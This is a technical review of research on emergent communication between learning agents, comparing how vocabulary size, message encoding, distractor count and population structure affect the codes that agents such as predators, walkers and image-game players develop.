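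Li and colleagues built channels that carry either one-hot messages or bit strings. A one-hot message is a list of b numbers in which one entry is 1 and the rest are 0, so it is a choice among b symbols. In a bit string, each of the b numbers can be 0 or 1, which allows 2^b different messages. Li and colleagues call the number of possible messages the vocabulary size in both cases, although a bit string is strictly a message of b symbols from a vocabulary of two. A vocabulary size of 16 can therefore mean one 16-way choice or four yes-or-no choices.

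| Encoding | Possible messages | Scores the sender computes | Numbers in the message |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-hot, b = 16 | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| Bit string, b = 4 | 16 | 8 | 4 |
| One-hot, b = 256 | 256 | 256 | 256 |
| Bit string, b = 32 | 4.3 billion | 64 | 32 |

The table suggests why one-hot channels eventually get worse. The part of the network that chooses an action takes both the agent's own scores and the averaged message as input. A one-hot vocabulary of 256 adds 512 inputs to this part, while the 32-bit string adds only 96. The one-hot team has to learn to use its larger set of inputs from the same number of rounds.

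The two encodings also pose different learning problems. With 16 one-hot symbols, the receiver can attach any response to any symbol, but learning about one symbol doesn't help it with the other 15. With four bits, the receiver gets evidence about every bit from every message. This helps a lot when different bits can stand for different parts of the meaning, such as two bits for a target's row on a 4 × 4 grid and two for its column. Bits are harder to read when the meaning depends on how they combine. If 01 and 10 both mean "left" while 00 and 11 both mean "right", the receiver can't tell the direction from either bit alone, so it has to learn the combinations.

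Averaging can also make different sets of messages indistinguishable. If one teammate sends 01 and another sends 10, their plain average is (0.5, 0.5), the same as if they had sent 00 and 11. Averaging one-hot messages avoids this problem because it preserves the share of each symbol. Unequal attention weights can also separate the two cases. When Li and colleagues forced the weights to be equal in their pursuit task, performance fell much more for teams with discrete messages than for teams with continuous ones.

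Agents may not use the combinations of bits available to them. In *A perspective on multi-agent communication for information fusion* by Saha, Speranzon and colleagues (2019), one agent saw only the colours of three landmarks and the other saw only their shapes. Both had to reach the same target, but each knew the target only by the property it couldn't see. The agents sent k-bit messages at every step.

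| Bits per message | Possible messages | Messages the agents mainly used | Episodes in which both reached the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 80% |
| 3 | 8 | 4 | 89.5% |
| 4 | 16 | 5 | 98.9% |

With k bits, the agents mainly used k + 1 messages. With three bits, these were 000, 100, 010 and 001, in effect a one-hot code with a blank. Extra bits still helped because they changed what the agents referred to. With three bits, the messages meant "topmost", "leftmost" and "bottommost" landmark, which failed if the target was in the middle or furthest right. With four, the colour agent had one message each for circle, triangle and square.

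Saha and colleagues did not train a team without communication, so the gain over silence at each size is unknown. They also found that the reward could matter far more than the channel. In a harder version with six landmarks and four bits, agents penalized only for distance stood still and ignored each other, and both reached the target in 0.5% of episodes. Adding a reward for touching the target raised this to 61.6%.

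### Pursuit and walking

Li and colleagues' second task is a hunt on a 7 × 7 grid with four predators and four prey. A capture earns 10 points and requires at least two predators next to the prey, while a lone attempt loses 0.5 points. Each predator sees two squares in every direction but can't see its teammates, so it doesn't know whether help is near.

Teams that could send messages were compared with two silent teams. One silent team could see its teammates, and the other, like the teams with messages, could not. Every team with messages scored between these two, and those with discrete messages scored far above the silent team that could not see its teammates. Larger vocabularies did better up to a point, and the 32-bit string matched the continuous messages. When the number of possible messages was the same, one-hot messages did slightly better than bit strings.

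In the third task, Multi-Walker, three two-legged robots carry a long package and lose many points if a robot or the package falls. Each robot senses its own joints and the package, but not its neighbours. One-hot messages did about as well as continuous ones and worked best with 32 symbols. With 256 symbols, the return dropped below that of the silent team. Bit strings did worse than one-hot messages and got worse as they got longer, with results that varied much more from run to run.

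The encoding that benefited most from a larger vocabulary in the lever game did worse with one here. Li and colleagues don't explain the reversal. One possible reason is that posture changes smoothly during walking. Each additional bit adds a threshold that a slight leg movement can cross, flipping the bit, so longer strings change more often when nothing important has happened.

In Multi-Walker, most teams with messages also did better than a silent team whose robots could sense their neighbours and the ground. Li and colleagues suggest this is because messages reach all three robots, whereas a robot at one end can sense only the one beside it.

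### Did the agents use the messages?

Li and colleagues measured listening in the pursuit task by training a separate network to predict an agent's action from the messages it received. They measured signalling by training another to predict the action from the message the agent sent.

Both kinds of prediction tended to improve as messages got larger. Listening was strongest with continuous messages, closely followed by bit strings of the same length. With 32 or fewer possible messages, listening was stronger with one-hot messages than with bit strings. Signalling was weakest with one-hot messages by a large margin, while bit strings caught up with continuous messages and overtook them at 32 bits.

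These scores are weak evidence that a larger vocabulary makes agents communicate more. A longer message gives the predicting network more input, whether or not the receiver uses it. Two predators near the same prey may also send similar messages and act alike without influencing each other.

The signalling scores have another problem. Training can't pass errors back through a discrete symbol, so Li and colleagues also connected the sender's message scores to its own choice of action. The part of the network that produces messages therefore learns by helping the sender act well. The sender's messages would predict its actions even if no teammate listened, much as they did for Lowe and colleagues' agents with shared layers.

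Better evidence comes from a test in which Li and colleagues replaced one predator's messages. Each message was a four-bit string, so there were 16 possible messages. Returns were highest when the predator chose its own messages and lower when a person chose them using a map of past situations and the messages that went with them. Returns were lowest when the messages were random, so the other predators were reacting to what they received. The person played only 20 episodes, compared with 200 for each of the other two conditions. Li and colleagues didn't repeat the test with other vocabulary sizes.

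### Foraging with a symbol at every step

In those tasks the agents mostly gained from more possible messages, at least at first. A later paper, *From Grunts to Grammar* (Piriyajitakonkij, Pan and colleagues, 2025), found almost no effect on success. Its task puts two agents on a 5 × 5 grid with two items of different value. Each agent sees only the squares next to it and the score of one item. The agents can't see each other, and each sends one symbol per step. To succeed, both must pick up the more valuable item at the same moment. Unlike Li and colleagues' agents, they have separate networks and learn independently.

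The researchers trained groups of three agents, paired at random, with four vocabulary sizes. The table shows the agents' average success with others in their group and with copies of themselves. The last column is topographic similarity, a correlation that is high when messages with similar meanings also look similar.

| V | Possible sequences of five symbols | Success with training partners | Success with a copy of itself | Topographic similarity |
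|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1,024 | 97.2% | 93.9% | 0.31 ± 0.11 |
| 8 | 32,768 | 97.5% | 88.0% | 0.35 ± 0.03 |
| 16 | about 1 million | 97.8% | 93.3% | 0.31 ± 0.05 |
| 32 | about 34 million | 97.7% | 93.1% | 0.25 ± 0.03 |

Success with training partners varied by less than one percentage point. With four symbols, the agents already succeeded 97% of the time, so they had little left to gain.

A vocabulary of four symbols is enough because agents can send several in a row. An episode lasts about five steps and each symbol arrives one step late, so only the first four arrive in time to be used. Those four can form 4^4 = 256 different sequences, and each agent has a memory that lets it combine symbols that arrive at different times. An item can be in one of ten places, and if agents distinguish ten levels of value, there are only 100 combinations to describe.

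By this count, the interesting size would have been V = 2, which allows only 16 sequences in the first four steps, but Piriyajitakonkij and colleagues didn't test it. They also didn't report episode length for each vocabulary size, though a larger vocabulary might have let agents exchange the same information in fewer steps and finish sooner.

The comparison with silent agents covers only V = 4 and hard episodes, in which both items had high scores. Agents with messages succeeded in 85% of these episodes, silent agents that could see each other in 60%, and silent agents that couldn't in 40%. Seeing a partner therefore gave almost half the benefit of four symbols. Agents with messages took about six steps per successful episode, compared with five for silent agents that couldn't see each other, because exchanging messages took time.

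Topographic similarity may be lower at V = 32 because agents with plenty of symbols have less reason to reuse them systematically, as Piriyajitakonkij and colleagues expected. The evidence is thin, because they did three training runs per size and the gap between 4 and 32 symbols is smaller than the spread among the 4-symbol runs. The measure itself may also depend on V. If it counts how many symbols differ between two sequences, two unrelated sequences will match in a given position one time in four with 4 symbols and one time in 32 with 32, so a large vocabulary makes most pairs look equally different.

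### One symbol and no memory

Vocabulary size matters much more if the agents can't combine symbols over time. In *RAVEN*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested two agents that must each reach one of three coloured landmarks, but only an agent's partner knows which one it should reach. Each agent sends a symbol at every step, which arrives one step later. The return is always negative, but it is higher the closer the agents get to their landmarks. A silent team scored −19.27.

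Their method, RAVEN, computes the code instead of leaving it to trial and error. First, a "teacher" network that sees everything learns how good each move is in each situation. RAVEN then sorts the sender's situations into 12 types and checks all 611,501 ways of dividing them among four symbols. It keeps the division that preserves the most information about which moves are better for the receiver. The sender learns this code and then stops changing, and the receiver learns to read it.

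The search compares moves separately for each kind of situation the receiver might be in. Suppose the sender knows either X or Y. On the east side, the receiver should go left for X and right for Y, and on the west side it should do the reverse. Averaging over both sides hides this difference, so X and Y get the same symbol. Treating the sides separately shows that X and Y need different symbols, and the receiver can work out the direction because it knows which side it is on.

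Sun and colleagues ran each version ten times with four symbols and with two. The table shows the gain in return over the silent team.

| How the code arises | Gain with 2 symbols | Gain with 4 symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Search over all codes | 4.49 | 9.82 |
| Sender and receiver learn together | 2.47 | 4.78 |
| Search that averages over the receiver's situations | 0.63 | 1.64 |

Doubling the vocabulary at least roughly doubled the gain in every row. The method mattered just as much, because two symbols with the best code did nearly as well as four symbols the agents had to learn themselves.

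The teacher, which sees everything, scored −8.52, so perfect communication could improve the score by at most about 10.75. Agents with four symbols achieved 91% of that gain, and agents with two achieved 42%. The 42% is close to the ceiling from naming games, where two symbols should provide half of the possible gain with three landmarks. That ceiling is only a rough guide here because this task gives partial credit for near misses.

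The foraging agents could have got around such a limit by sending two symbols in a row, but these agents can't, because the receiver reads only the latest symbol and has no memory of earlier ones. Further tests confirm that symbols sent after the first step added almost nothing. When the agents sent a symbol only at the first step and the receiver kept it for the rest of the episode, the return fell from −9.78 to −9.84.

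A second version of RAVEN needs no teacher, and its agents have a memory. Sun and colleagues used it in a pursuit task where three agents, each able to see only one square around itself, had to reach the same prey within 20 steps. With four symbols, the agents succeeded 96.0% of the time, compared with 53.2% for the same network without a channel. The size of this gain is uncertain (the 95% interval runs from 15.5 to 70.2 percentage points). In another task, where every agent could see all the landmarks it had to cover, four symbols improved the return only from −31.87 to −29.00.

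The value of four symbols also depends on team size. In one set of tests, the agents formed a ring in which only an agent's predecessor knew its goal. Removing the messages from trained teams lowered their return by 6.44 points with three agents, 4.64 with four and only 0.41 with six. Sun and colleagues think messages between neighbours carry little useful information in the larger ring.

### Larger channels

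Sending more bits doesn't guarantee a better result. In the two-agent landmark task, Sun and colleagues compared RAVEN with existing methods that learn messages differently. One that used 96 bits per message scored −21.34, worse than the silent team. Another used 2,048 bits and scored −14.98, slightly worse than RAVEN's best code did with one bit. These methods differ in much more than message size, so the comparison doesn't isolate its effect. On a hard StarCraft battle, a method with 4,096-bit messages won 94.5% of games, while RAVEN won 87.4% with two bits.

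If the method stays the same, shrinking the messages tends to hurt team performance. *Robust and Efficient Communication for Multi-Agent Learning* (2026) compressed continuous messages to between 80% and 20% of their original size, and performance fell as compression increased.

Even so, a smaller vocabulary sometimes reduces performance only slightly. Farooq and Iqbal (2026), in *Bandwidth-Efficient Multi-Agent Communication through Information Bottleneck and Vector Quantization*, simulated four robots that search a 20 × 20 grid for three to five targets. The robots turn what they see into one of a fixed number of learned symbols, and a gate controls whether they send it at each step. Teams without communication succeeded in 13.8% of episodes.

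With 16 symbols, teams succeeded in 38.8% of episodes and sent 800 bits per episode, which fits about 200 messages of 4 bits each. With two other vocabulary sizes, they sent 600 and 1,201 bits. If they also sent about 200 messages per episode, each message had 3 or 6 bits, so those vocabularies probably had 8 and 64 symbols.

| Probable vocabulary size | Bits per episode | Success rate | Gain over silence |
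|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 600 | 36.2% | 22.4 points |
| 16 | 800 | 38.8% | 25.0 points |
| 64 | 1,201 | 39.1% | 25.3 points |

Eight symbols gave about 90% of the gain that 16 gave, and going to 64 added 0.3 points, far less than the variation between runs. A likely reason is that the robots' effective vocabulary was smaller than the number of symbols available. With 16 symbols, the entropy of their messages was 3.1 bits out of a possible 4, equivalent to using about nine symbols equally often.

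How often the robots sent a message made a bigger difference. With a looser gate they sent 1,201 bits per episode and success dropped to 35.2%. Stricter gates cut the traffic to 450 and then 200 bits, and success fell to 32.1% and 18.9%. Farooq and Iqbal tested only this simulated task. They also trained teams of other sizes, always with 16 symbols, and success fell from 45.2% with two robots to 31.8% with eight. They list a shortage of symbols and the difficulty of coordinating more robots as possible causes, but they didn't test the larger teams with a larger vocabulary.

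## Describing pictures with one symbol

In a referential game, success depends entirely on the message, whereas a robot team can succeed partly through good habits. The sender sees a target picture and sends one symbol. The receiver then has to pick out the target from among other pictures, called distractors. The only change from Lewis's game is that the receiver chooses among the few pictures in front of it, rather than among all possible pictures.

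### Two photographs, ten or a hundred symbols

Lazaridou, Peysakhovich and Baroni (2016), in *Multi-Agent Cooperation and the Emergence of (Natural) Language*, were among the first to have neural networks play this game with real photographs. Each round used photographs of two different kinds of object, drawn from 463 kinds such as cats, apples and cars. Both agents saw both photographs, but only the sender knew which was the target. The agents learned using REINFORCE.

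The experiment compared two sender designs. The "agnostic" sender fed both photographs into a general-purpose network, while the "informed" sender was built to match up the two photographs feature by feature. Each design had either 10 or 100 symbols. The ranges in the table cover two ways of turning a photograph into numbers.

| Sender | Symbols available | Symbols used | Success | Purity | Purity by chance |
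|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informed | 10 | 10 | 100% | 32–35% | 15–17% |
| Informed | 100 | 38–58 | 100% | 41–46% | 18–19% |
| Agnostic | 10 | 2 | 99% | 20–21% | 5–6% |
| Agnostic | 100 | 2 | 99% | 19–21% | 4–6% |

Increasing the vocabulary from 10 to 100 symbols made no difference to success with either sender design. The agnostic sender used two symbols in both cases and still almost never failed.

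Purity measures how well the symbols match 20 broad categories, such as mammals and weapons. Lazaridou and colleagues grouped the objects by the symbol the sender most often sent for them, then calculated the share of objects that belong to the most common category in their group. Random groups also score higher when there are more of them, so raw purity is biased toward senders that used more symbols. The 58-symbol code scored 27 points above chance, compared with 15 points for the two-symbol codes.

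### Why two symbols are enough

Two symbols are enough because the sender can compare the two photographs, for example by average brightness, and signal whether the target is the brighter or the darker one. This takes one bit, however many kinds of object there are. If both agents see n photographs, n symbols are enough, one for each rank from brightest to darkest.

Two symbols do much worse if the sender ignores the distractor. Suppose it sorts all pictures into V equally common groups and sends the symbol for the target's group. The receiver picks a candidate from that group, and guesses if there are several. Its average chance of success follows the formula for random naming codes, with the n candidates in place of the states:

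V × [1 − (1 − 1/V)^n] / n.

If the groups have unequal sizes, the success rate is lower.

| Symbols V | 1 distractor | 8 distractors | 127 distractors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75% | 22% | 1.6% |
| 10 | 95% | 68% | 7.8% |
| 100 | 99.5% | 96% | 57% |
| 2,048 | 99.98% | 99.8% | 97% |

With one distractor, ten symbols are nearly as good as 2,048. With 127 distractors they are almost useless.

With two symbols, the agnostic sender succeeded 99% of the time. It could have reached only 75% by describing the target alone, so its choice of symbol must have depended on the distractor too. Lazaridou and colleagues thought that the two symbols roughly separated living from non-living things, but even a perfect split of that kind couldn't do better than 75%. A comparison such as "the target is the more animal-like of the two" would explain both the success rate and the pattern they saw, though nobody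 has shown that the sender used one.

In a second version of the game, the two agents saw different photographs of the same kind of object. If the target was a dog, the sender might see a Chihuahua and the receiver a Boston terrier. This kept the agents from relying on the details of one image. Comparing pictures still worked for the agnostic sender, which reached 92% success using two of 100 available symbols and 98% using three of ten.

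So agents can succeed nearly 100% of the time with a code that carries one bit per round. An outsider who saw only the symbol would learn very little about the picture. The small effective vocabulary that Toquebiau and colleagues found in scenes with two objects fits the same explanation.

### Agents that communicate about noise

The informed sender used many more symbols. To test whether it was describing what was in the photographs, Bouchacourt and Baroni (2018), in *How agents see things*, rebuilt the game with this sender and 100 symbols. They then measured how similar each pair of photographs was in the agents' networks after training. The sender's similarities matched the receiver's almost perfectly, with a correlation of 0.98, but each agent's had a correlation of only 0.33 with the similarities in the original image data. Two photographs of avocados had a similarity of 0.82 in the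 image data and −0.27 in the trained sender. For a cabin in a field and a telephone, the similarity rose from 0.02 to 0.94.

The researchers then replaced the photographs with lists of random numbers. Agents that had trained on identical photographs picked the right list 95% of the time, and agents that had trained on different photographs of the same objects picked it 87% of the time. Guessing would give 50%. A symbol that meant "dog" or "chair" would not help them choose between two lists of random numbers, so the agents must have been using some low-level property of the data.

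A standard check on codes learned from pictures is to train the agents on real pictures, stop all learning, and then have them play the game with images of noise. If the agents still do much better than chance, their symbols don't stand for the things in the pictures.

Bouchacourt and Baroni also swapped target and distractor in 1,000 pairs of noise, and the sender's preferred symbol changed more than 99% of the time. They took this as a sign that the sender compares its two inputs. With 100 symbols the test is weak, because a sender that ignored the distractor and used all its symbols equally would also change symbols 99% of the time. With two symbols, that sender would change only half the time. They report the same patterns for vocabularies from 2 to 1,000 symbols, which makes their interpretation more convincing.

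The formula above also gives a reason to distrust high scores. It depends on how evenly the sender spreads pictures over its symbols, and pictures that share a symbol need not have anything in common. If the sender assigned symbols to pictures at random, a receiver that memorised the assignment would do just as well as with sensible groups. *Semantics and Spatiality of Emergent Communication* (Ben Zion, Carmeli and colleagues, 2024) proves a general version of this. It calls a code semantically consistent if two inputs with the same message are, on average, more alike than two inputs picked at random, and shows that in a game where the receiver chooses among candidates, a code can be optimal without being consistent.

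The result changes if the receiver has to reconstruct the input and is penalised by the squared distance between its reconstruction and the original. Under mild assumptions, every optimal code is then consistent, much as each of the best words in Jäger and colleagues' game covers a region of neighbouring states. The receiver's task therefore influences what the symbols mean, whatever the vocabulary size.

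### A sender that sees only the target

In *Interpretable agent communication from scratch*, Dessì, Kharitonov and Baroni (2021) showed the sender only the target, so it could not compare the target with the other photographs. The receiver had to find the target among 128 photographs, where random guessing would succeed 0.8% of the time. The agents learned to process images from scratch, using 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 categories, and trained with the Gumbel-Softmax relaxation. During training, the sender and receiver saw the target with different random crops, colour changes and blurring.

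The next table shows their results for five vocabulary sizes. The ceiling comes from the formula above. The unfamiliar pictures come from 80 categories that the agents never saw in training.

| Symbols available | Ceiling | Success, familiar categories | Success, unfamiliar categories | Symbols in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 88.6% | 68.8% | 62.9% | 512 |
| 1,024 | 94.0% | 76.3% | 66.3% | 1,023 |
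| 2,048 | 97.0% | 81.5% | 72.0% | 2,042 |
| 3,072 | 98.0% | 81.5% | 70.6% | 2,573 |
| 4,096 | 98.5% | 77.7% | 66.7% | 2,461 |

Success rose until the agents had about 2,000 symbols, stayed level, and then fell. The ceiling keeps rising, so the fall at 4,096 symbols must come from learning. The agents were closest to the ceiling with 2,048 symbols, about 15 points below it, and furthest from it with 4,096, about 21 points below. When Dessì and colleagues repeated the 2,048-symbol run five times, success ranged only from 81.1% to 81.6%. If results at the other sizes are as stable, the 3.8-point drop is real.

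The agents used nearly every symbol in vocabularies of up to 2,048, but only around 2,500 when 3,072 or 4,096 were available. Dessì and colleagues suggest that this is the natural number of symbols for describing their training pictures. Only those two vocabularies were large enough to show this plateau, and the count includes any symbol that the sender used even once for some 50,000 test pictures. In a picture game with strings of symbols, *VQEL* (2025) reports that the share of symbols in use also fell at much smaller sizes, as the vocabulary grew from 10 to 100, for two standard training methods.

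Dessì and colleagues were surprised that 1,024 symbols weren't enough for 1,000 categories. But the receiver has to find one particular photograph, and in about 12% of rounds at least one of the 127 distractors belongs to the target's category. A sender that named every category perfectly would succeed about 94% of the time, and finer distinctions could raise that further. The agents did make distinctions that cut across the categories, using some symbols for birds on branches, dogs indoors or objects that glow in the dark. These distinctions helped with unfamiliar pictures because they could still apply, for example to an unfamiliar bird on a branch.

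A larger vocabulary also made the symbols match the categories more closely, but only up to a point. Dessì and colleagues measured this with a version of mutual information that runs from 0 to 1. The score was 0.48 with 512 symbols, 0.53 with 1,024 and 0.58 with all three larger vocabularies.

The agents passed the noise check at every vocabulary size, with success rates on random images at or near the 0.8% expected from guessing. The random crops and colour changes seem to be the reason. Without them, agents with 2,048 symbols did better on real photographs but also succeeded on noise.

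| Training (2,048 symbols) | Success on real photographs | Success on noise |
|---|---|---|
| Altered pictures, separate vision networks | 81.5% | 0.8% |
| Altered pictures, shared vision network | 82.2% | 0.8% |
| Unaltered pictures, separate vision networks | 91.2% | 43.4% |
| Unaltered pictures, shared vision network | 92.8% | 84.7% |

The agents in the bottom row had the highest score and used all 2,048 symbols, but their symbols had no significant link to the categories. Neither a high success rate nor a large effective vocabulary is evidence that symbols describe what a person would see in the picture.

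A code can pass the noise check and still be poor. Dessì and colleagues trained Lazaridou's informed sender, which sees all the candidates, on the 128-picture game. With 128 symbols, it could in principle have succeeded every time by ranking the pictures. It passed the noise check, scoring 0.8%, but scored only 31.2% on real photographs.

### More distractors, more use for symbols

The ceilings show that a large vocabulary helps little when there is only one distractor. To test how this affects learning, Dessì and colleagues gave agents 2,048 symbols, varied the number of distractors in training, and then tested every pair of agents with 127 distractors.

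| Distractors in training | Success with 127 distractors |
|---|---|
| 1 | 7.3% |
| 31 | 63.2% |
| 63 | 76.1% |
| 127 | 81.5% |

Agents trained with one distractor learned little that helped them in the harder game with 127. On unfamiliar categories, they succeeded 87.2% of the time with one distractor and 7.4% with 127. An ideal code with only ten symbols would do better in both games, at 95% and 7.8%. Agents trained with 127 distractors succeeded 99.4% of the time with one, so training on the harder game also made them better at the easier one.

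In *Mutual Influence between Language and Perception in Multi-Agent Communication Games*, Ohmer, Marino and colleagues (2021) varied the vocabulary size and the number of distractors together. The pictures showed 64 kinds of object, combining four colours, four sizes and four shapes. The sender saw only the target, and the receiver often saw a different picture of the same kind of object. Messages were three symbols long, so vocabularies of 4, 8 and 12 symbols allowed 64, 512 and 1,728 messages. The smallest vocabulary was just large enough to give each kind of object its own message.

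In the standard game, with four symbols and two distractors, agents with ordinary vision networks succeeded 95.9% of the time, but their messages removed on average 68% of the uncertainty about the target's colour, size and shape. This could happen if, for example, the sender always gave the colour and shape but never the size. Only 3 of the other 63 kinds of object share the target's colour and shape, so with two random distractors the receiver would still succeed about 95% of the time. With eight distractors, it would succeed about 83% of the time, and the sender would have more reason to mention size.

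More distractors should therefore make the messages more informative, but the effect depended on vocabulary size. With four symbols, increasing the distractors from two to eight didn't increase the information in the messages. With 8 or 12 symbols, the messages carried more information even with two distractors, and eight distractors raised it further for some types of agent. Ohmer and colleagues attribute the four-symbol result to the limited vocabulary. But four symbols allow a perfect code, so the difficulty must be in learning one. The urn learners had the same problem, getting stuck most often when they had exactly as many symbols as states.

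Ohmer and colleagues trained some agents' vision networks to be especially sensitive to colour, size or shape. These agents' messages mostly described the attribute their network was most sensitive to, even with larger vocabularies and more distractors.

### Pointing to an object in a scene

*Learning to Refer* (Künkele and Dobnik, 2025) is the most direct recent test of vocabulary size. The pictures are computer-generated scenes of cubes, spheres and cylinders in two sizes and eight colours. The sender gets a cut-out of each object in the scene, with the target first. The receiver sees the whole scene, divided into a 14 × 14 grid, and distributes probability over the squares. Its score is the share of probability it places on the 3 × 3 block around the target.

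The agents played 128,000 games in each setting, with vocabularies of 2, 10, 16, 50 or 100 symbols and messages of up to two, three, four or six symbols. The three kinds of scene had one distractor with random attributes, four distractors with random attributes, or six to nine distractors that differed from the target only in colour. To measure how much the messages helped, Künkele and Dobnik trained a receiver on random messages. It scored 62.2%, 49.6% and 41.7% on the three kinds of scene, because a receiver can learn where objects tend to be without help from the messages.

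Each pair of agents either found a code and finished more than 20 points above this baseline, or finished at most a few points above it. The table shows how many of the four pairs, one for each maximum string length, found a code.

| Symbols | 1 distractor | 4 distractors | 6–9 distractors, colour only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 16 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| 50 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| 100 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
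| Best score | 96.2% | 84.0% | 67.9% |

With one distractor, agents succeeded with almost any vocabulary size, although those with two symbols did slightly worse. Agents with smaller vocabularies tended to learn faster. With more distractors, only agents with medium-sized vocabularies succeeded. Künkele and Dobnik conclude that medium-sized vocabularies and message lengths work best, because a very small vocabulary can't express enough and a very large one is too hard to learn.

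The second half of that explanation is easier to support than the first. There are 2 × 3 × 8 = 48 kinds of object, and ten symbols in strings of two make 100 messages. Any vocabulary of ten or more is therefore large enough to name every kind, so the failures with 100 symbols must come from learning. But two symbols should also have been enough in the third kind of scene, where the sender only has to name one of eight colours and strings of three make eight messages, so capacity alone can't explain why those pairs failed.

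The evidence for a best vocabulary size is only suggestive, because the table has one result per setting and the pattern is erratic. For example, with a vocabulary of ten symbols and four distractors, agents succeeded when strings could be up to two or six symbols long, but not three or four. If the five successes among the 20 settings with four distractors had been randomly distributed, all five would have had a middle-sized vocabulary about 5% of the time. The paper's text reports eight successes in 30 settings for these scenes, but its table lists 20 settings and five clear successes.

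Künkele and Dobnik also trained each agent alone, using ready-made descriptions in ordinary words such as "small", "brown" and "cylinder". In the colour-only scenes, the sender learned to produce a fully correct description 93% of the time, and the receiver put 95.3% of its probability in the right place. When the same two networks had to invent their own code, their best score was 67.9%, and 18 of the 20 pairs did no better, or barely better, than a receiver given random messages.

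## Ten agents who must share one code

The picture games had one sender and one receiver, so a code only had to work for that pair. In a larger group, every conversation can succeed even if the speakers use different codes. Suppose Ann says A for rain and Ben says C. A listener who has learned both signals will understand each of them, but Ann and Ben might not understand each other, and anyone who joins the group has to learn two codes.

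### How spare symbols let codes drift apart

Suppose Ann and Ben each need a symbol for rain and a symbol for sun, and the listener can't tell which of them is speaking. The listener is always right if no symbol means rain from one speaker and sun from the other. With only two symbols, once Ann uses A for rain and B for sun, Ben has to do the same. With a third symbol, C, he has three codes that work, listed here with the rain symbol first: A and B, A and C, or C and B.

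With V symbols, Ben has V − 1 working codes that use Ann's symbol for rain and (V − 2)² that don't.

| Symbols V | Ben's working codes | Codes with Ann's symbol for rain | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 67% |
| 4 | 7 | 3 | 43% |
| 10 | 73 | 9 | 12% |
| 100 | 9,703 | 99 | 1% |

Learners don't pick codes at random, so the last column isn't a forecast. But all these codes earn the same reward, so reward alone gives Ben no reason to prefer Ann's code.

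In *Emergent Communication under Varying Group Sizes and Connectivities* (2021), Kim and Oh studied groups in which half the agents could see only colours and the other half only shapes. Two agents, one of each kind, had to work together to find an object, such as a blue circle, among ten. As the groups grew into the hundreds, agents of the same kind sent less and less similar messages about the same scene, while the success rate held steady. Agents of the same kind never talked to each other, so they had no direct need to share a code.

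### Ten agents describing faces

Toquebiau and colleagues varied the vocabulary size in a population of ten agents. In each interaction, two randomly chosen agents see the same ten photographs of celebrities, in different orders. The speaker knows which photograph is the target and sends one symbol, and the listener picks a photograph.

Every agent has two small networks. One turns a photograph into a list of 64 numbers, and the other does the same for a symbol. The more closely the two lists match, the better the symbol fits the photograph. To speak, an agent scores each symbol by how well it fits the target, minus roughly how well it fits the closest rival photograph. For example, a symbol that goes with grey hair scores well if only the target has grey hair, but badly if a rival does too. To listen, the agent picks the photograph that fits the symbol best.

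Both agents learn after every interaction. The speaker uses REINFORCE, so it learns only from successes. The listener finds out which photograph was the target after both successes and failures, and links the symbol to it more strongly.

The listener also learns to imitate the speaker. It adjusts its networks so that it would be more likely to send the symbol it just heard if it were the speaker in the same scene. This imitation objective has a weight of 0.2, compared with 1 for picking the right photograph.

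These agents alternate between speaking and listening. For comparison, Toquebiau and colleagues trained populations without imitation in which five agents always spoke and the other five always listened. Each agent took part in as many interactions as before.

Conventionality can be read as the share of speaker pairs that use the same signal for the same target. If three of five speakers say A, one says B and one says C, then three of the ten pairs match and conventionality is 30%. If all five say A in a second scene, conventionality there is 100%, and the average over the two scenes is 65%.

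Toquebiau and colleagues trained both kinds of population for two million interactions with 2, 5, 10, 35, 50, 100, 150, 250 and 500 symbols. The table shows three of these sizes.

| Symbols V | Success, two-way agents | Conventionality, two-way agents | Symbols in use, two-way agents | Conventionality, fixed roles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 76% | over 90% | 10 | 81% |
| 100 | over 96% | over 81% | 31–35 | 18% |
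| 500 | over 96% | over 81% | 31–35 | 6% |

With two symbols, the two-way agents succeeded 19.8% of the time, just under the 20% maximum possible with two symbols in a scene of ten faces.

With ten symbols, a speaker that ignored the other nine faces could succeed at most 65% of the time. The agents reached 76%, so they must have taken the other faces into account. The same holds for larger vocabularies. With 33 symbols, such a speaker could succeed at most 87% of the time, and the agents exceeded 96%.

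Once the two-way agents had at least 35 symbols to choose from, they settled on 31 to 35, even when the vocabulary had 500. With a vocabulary of 100 symbols, one common symbol tended to go with smiling, young and blond faces, and another with older, grey-haired men.

A small vocabulary made the two-way agents agree slightly more. With ten symbols or fewer, conventionality was above 90%, a gain of about ten points at most, but success was at least 20 points lower.

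The agents with fixed roles behaved much as we would expect from Ann and Ben's arithmetic. With ten symbols, about eight of the ten pairs of speakers matched in a typical scene. With 100 symbols, fewer than two pairs matched, and with 500, fewer than one. The listeners still picked the right face more than 84% of the time when they had plenty of symbols. The number of symbols in use rose only from 30 with V = 35 to 64 with V = 500.

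The separate codes are easier to see in simpler scenes. When each scene held only two objects, a population with five fixed speakers used about 20 of its 100 symbols, and its conventionality was 1.6%. Two-way agents used about four symbols. The fixed-speaker results are what we would expect if each of the five speakers had a private code of four symbols.

### Roles, imitation or training time?

The two populations differ both in their roles and in whether they imitate. To separate the effects of these differences, Toquebiau and colleagues trained both kinds of population on the faces with three imitation weights, always with 100 symbols.

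| Imitation weight | Success, two-way | Conventionality, two-way | Success, fixed roles | Conventionality, fixed roles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.6% | 68.4% | 88.5% | 13.8% |
| 0.2 | 97.4% | 82.7% | 86.1% | 18.9% |
| 1 | 89.3% | 87.3% | 76.6% | 33.8% |

Letting agents switch roles affects conventionality more than imitation does, raising it by 55 points without any imitation. Imitation at the usual weight adds 14 points for agents that switch roles and 5 for agents with fixed roles, but a higher weight somewhat reduces success for both.

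But imitation may be what keeps the vocabulary compact. Two-way agents without it used about 77 of the 100 symbols, compared with 36 for those with it. Toquebiau and colleagues tested different vocabulary sizes only with imitation, so nobody knows whether agents without it would also settle on a fixed number of symbols.

Imitation also can't have the same effect in the two populations, because in the one with fixed roles only the listeners imitate, and they never speak. The speakers never hear each other. A fairer test of imitation alone would let the five speakers overhear one another.

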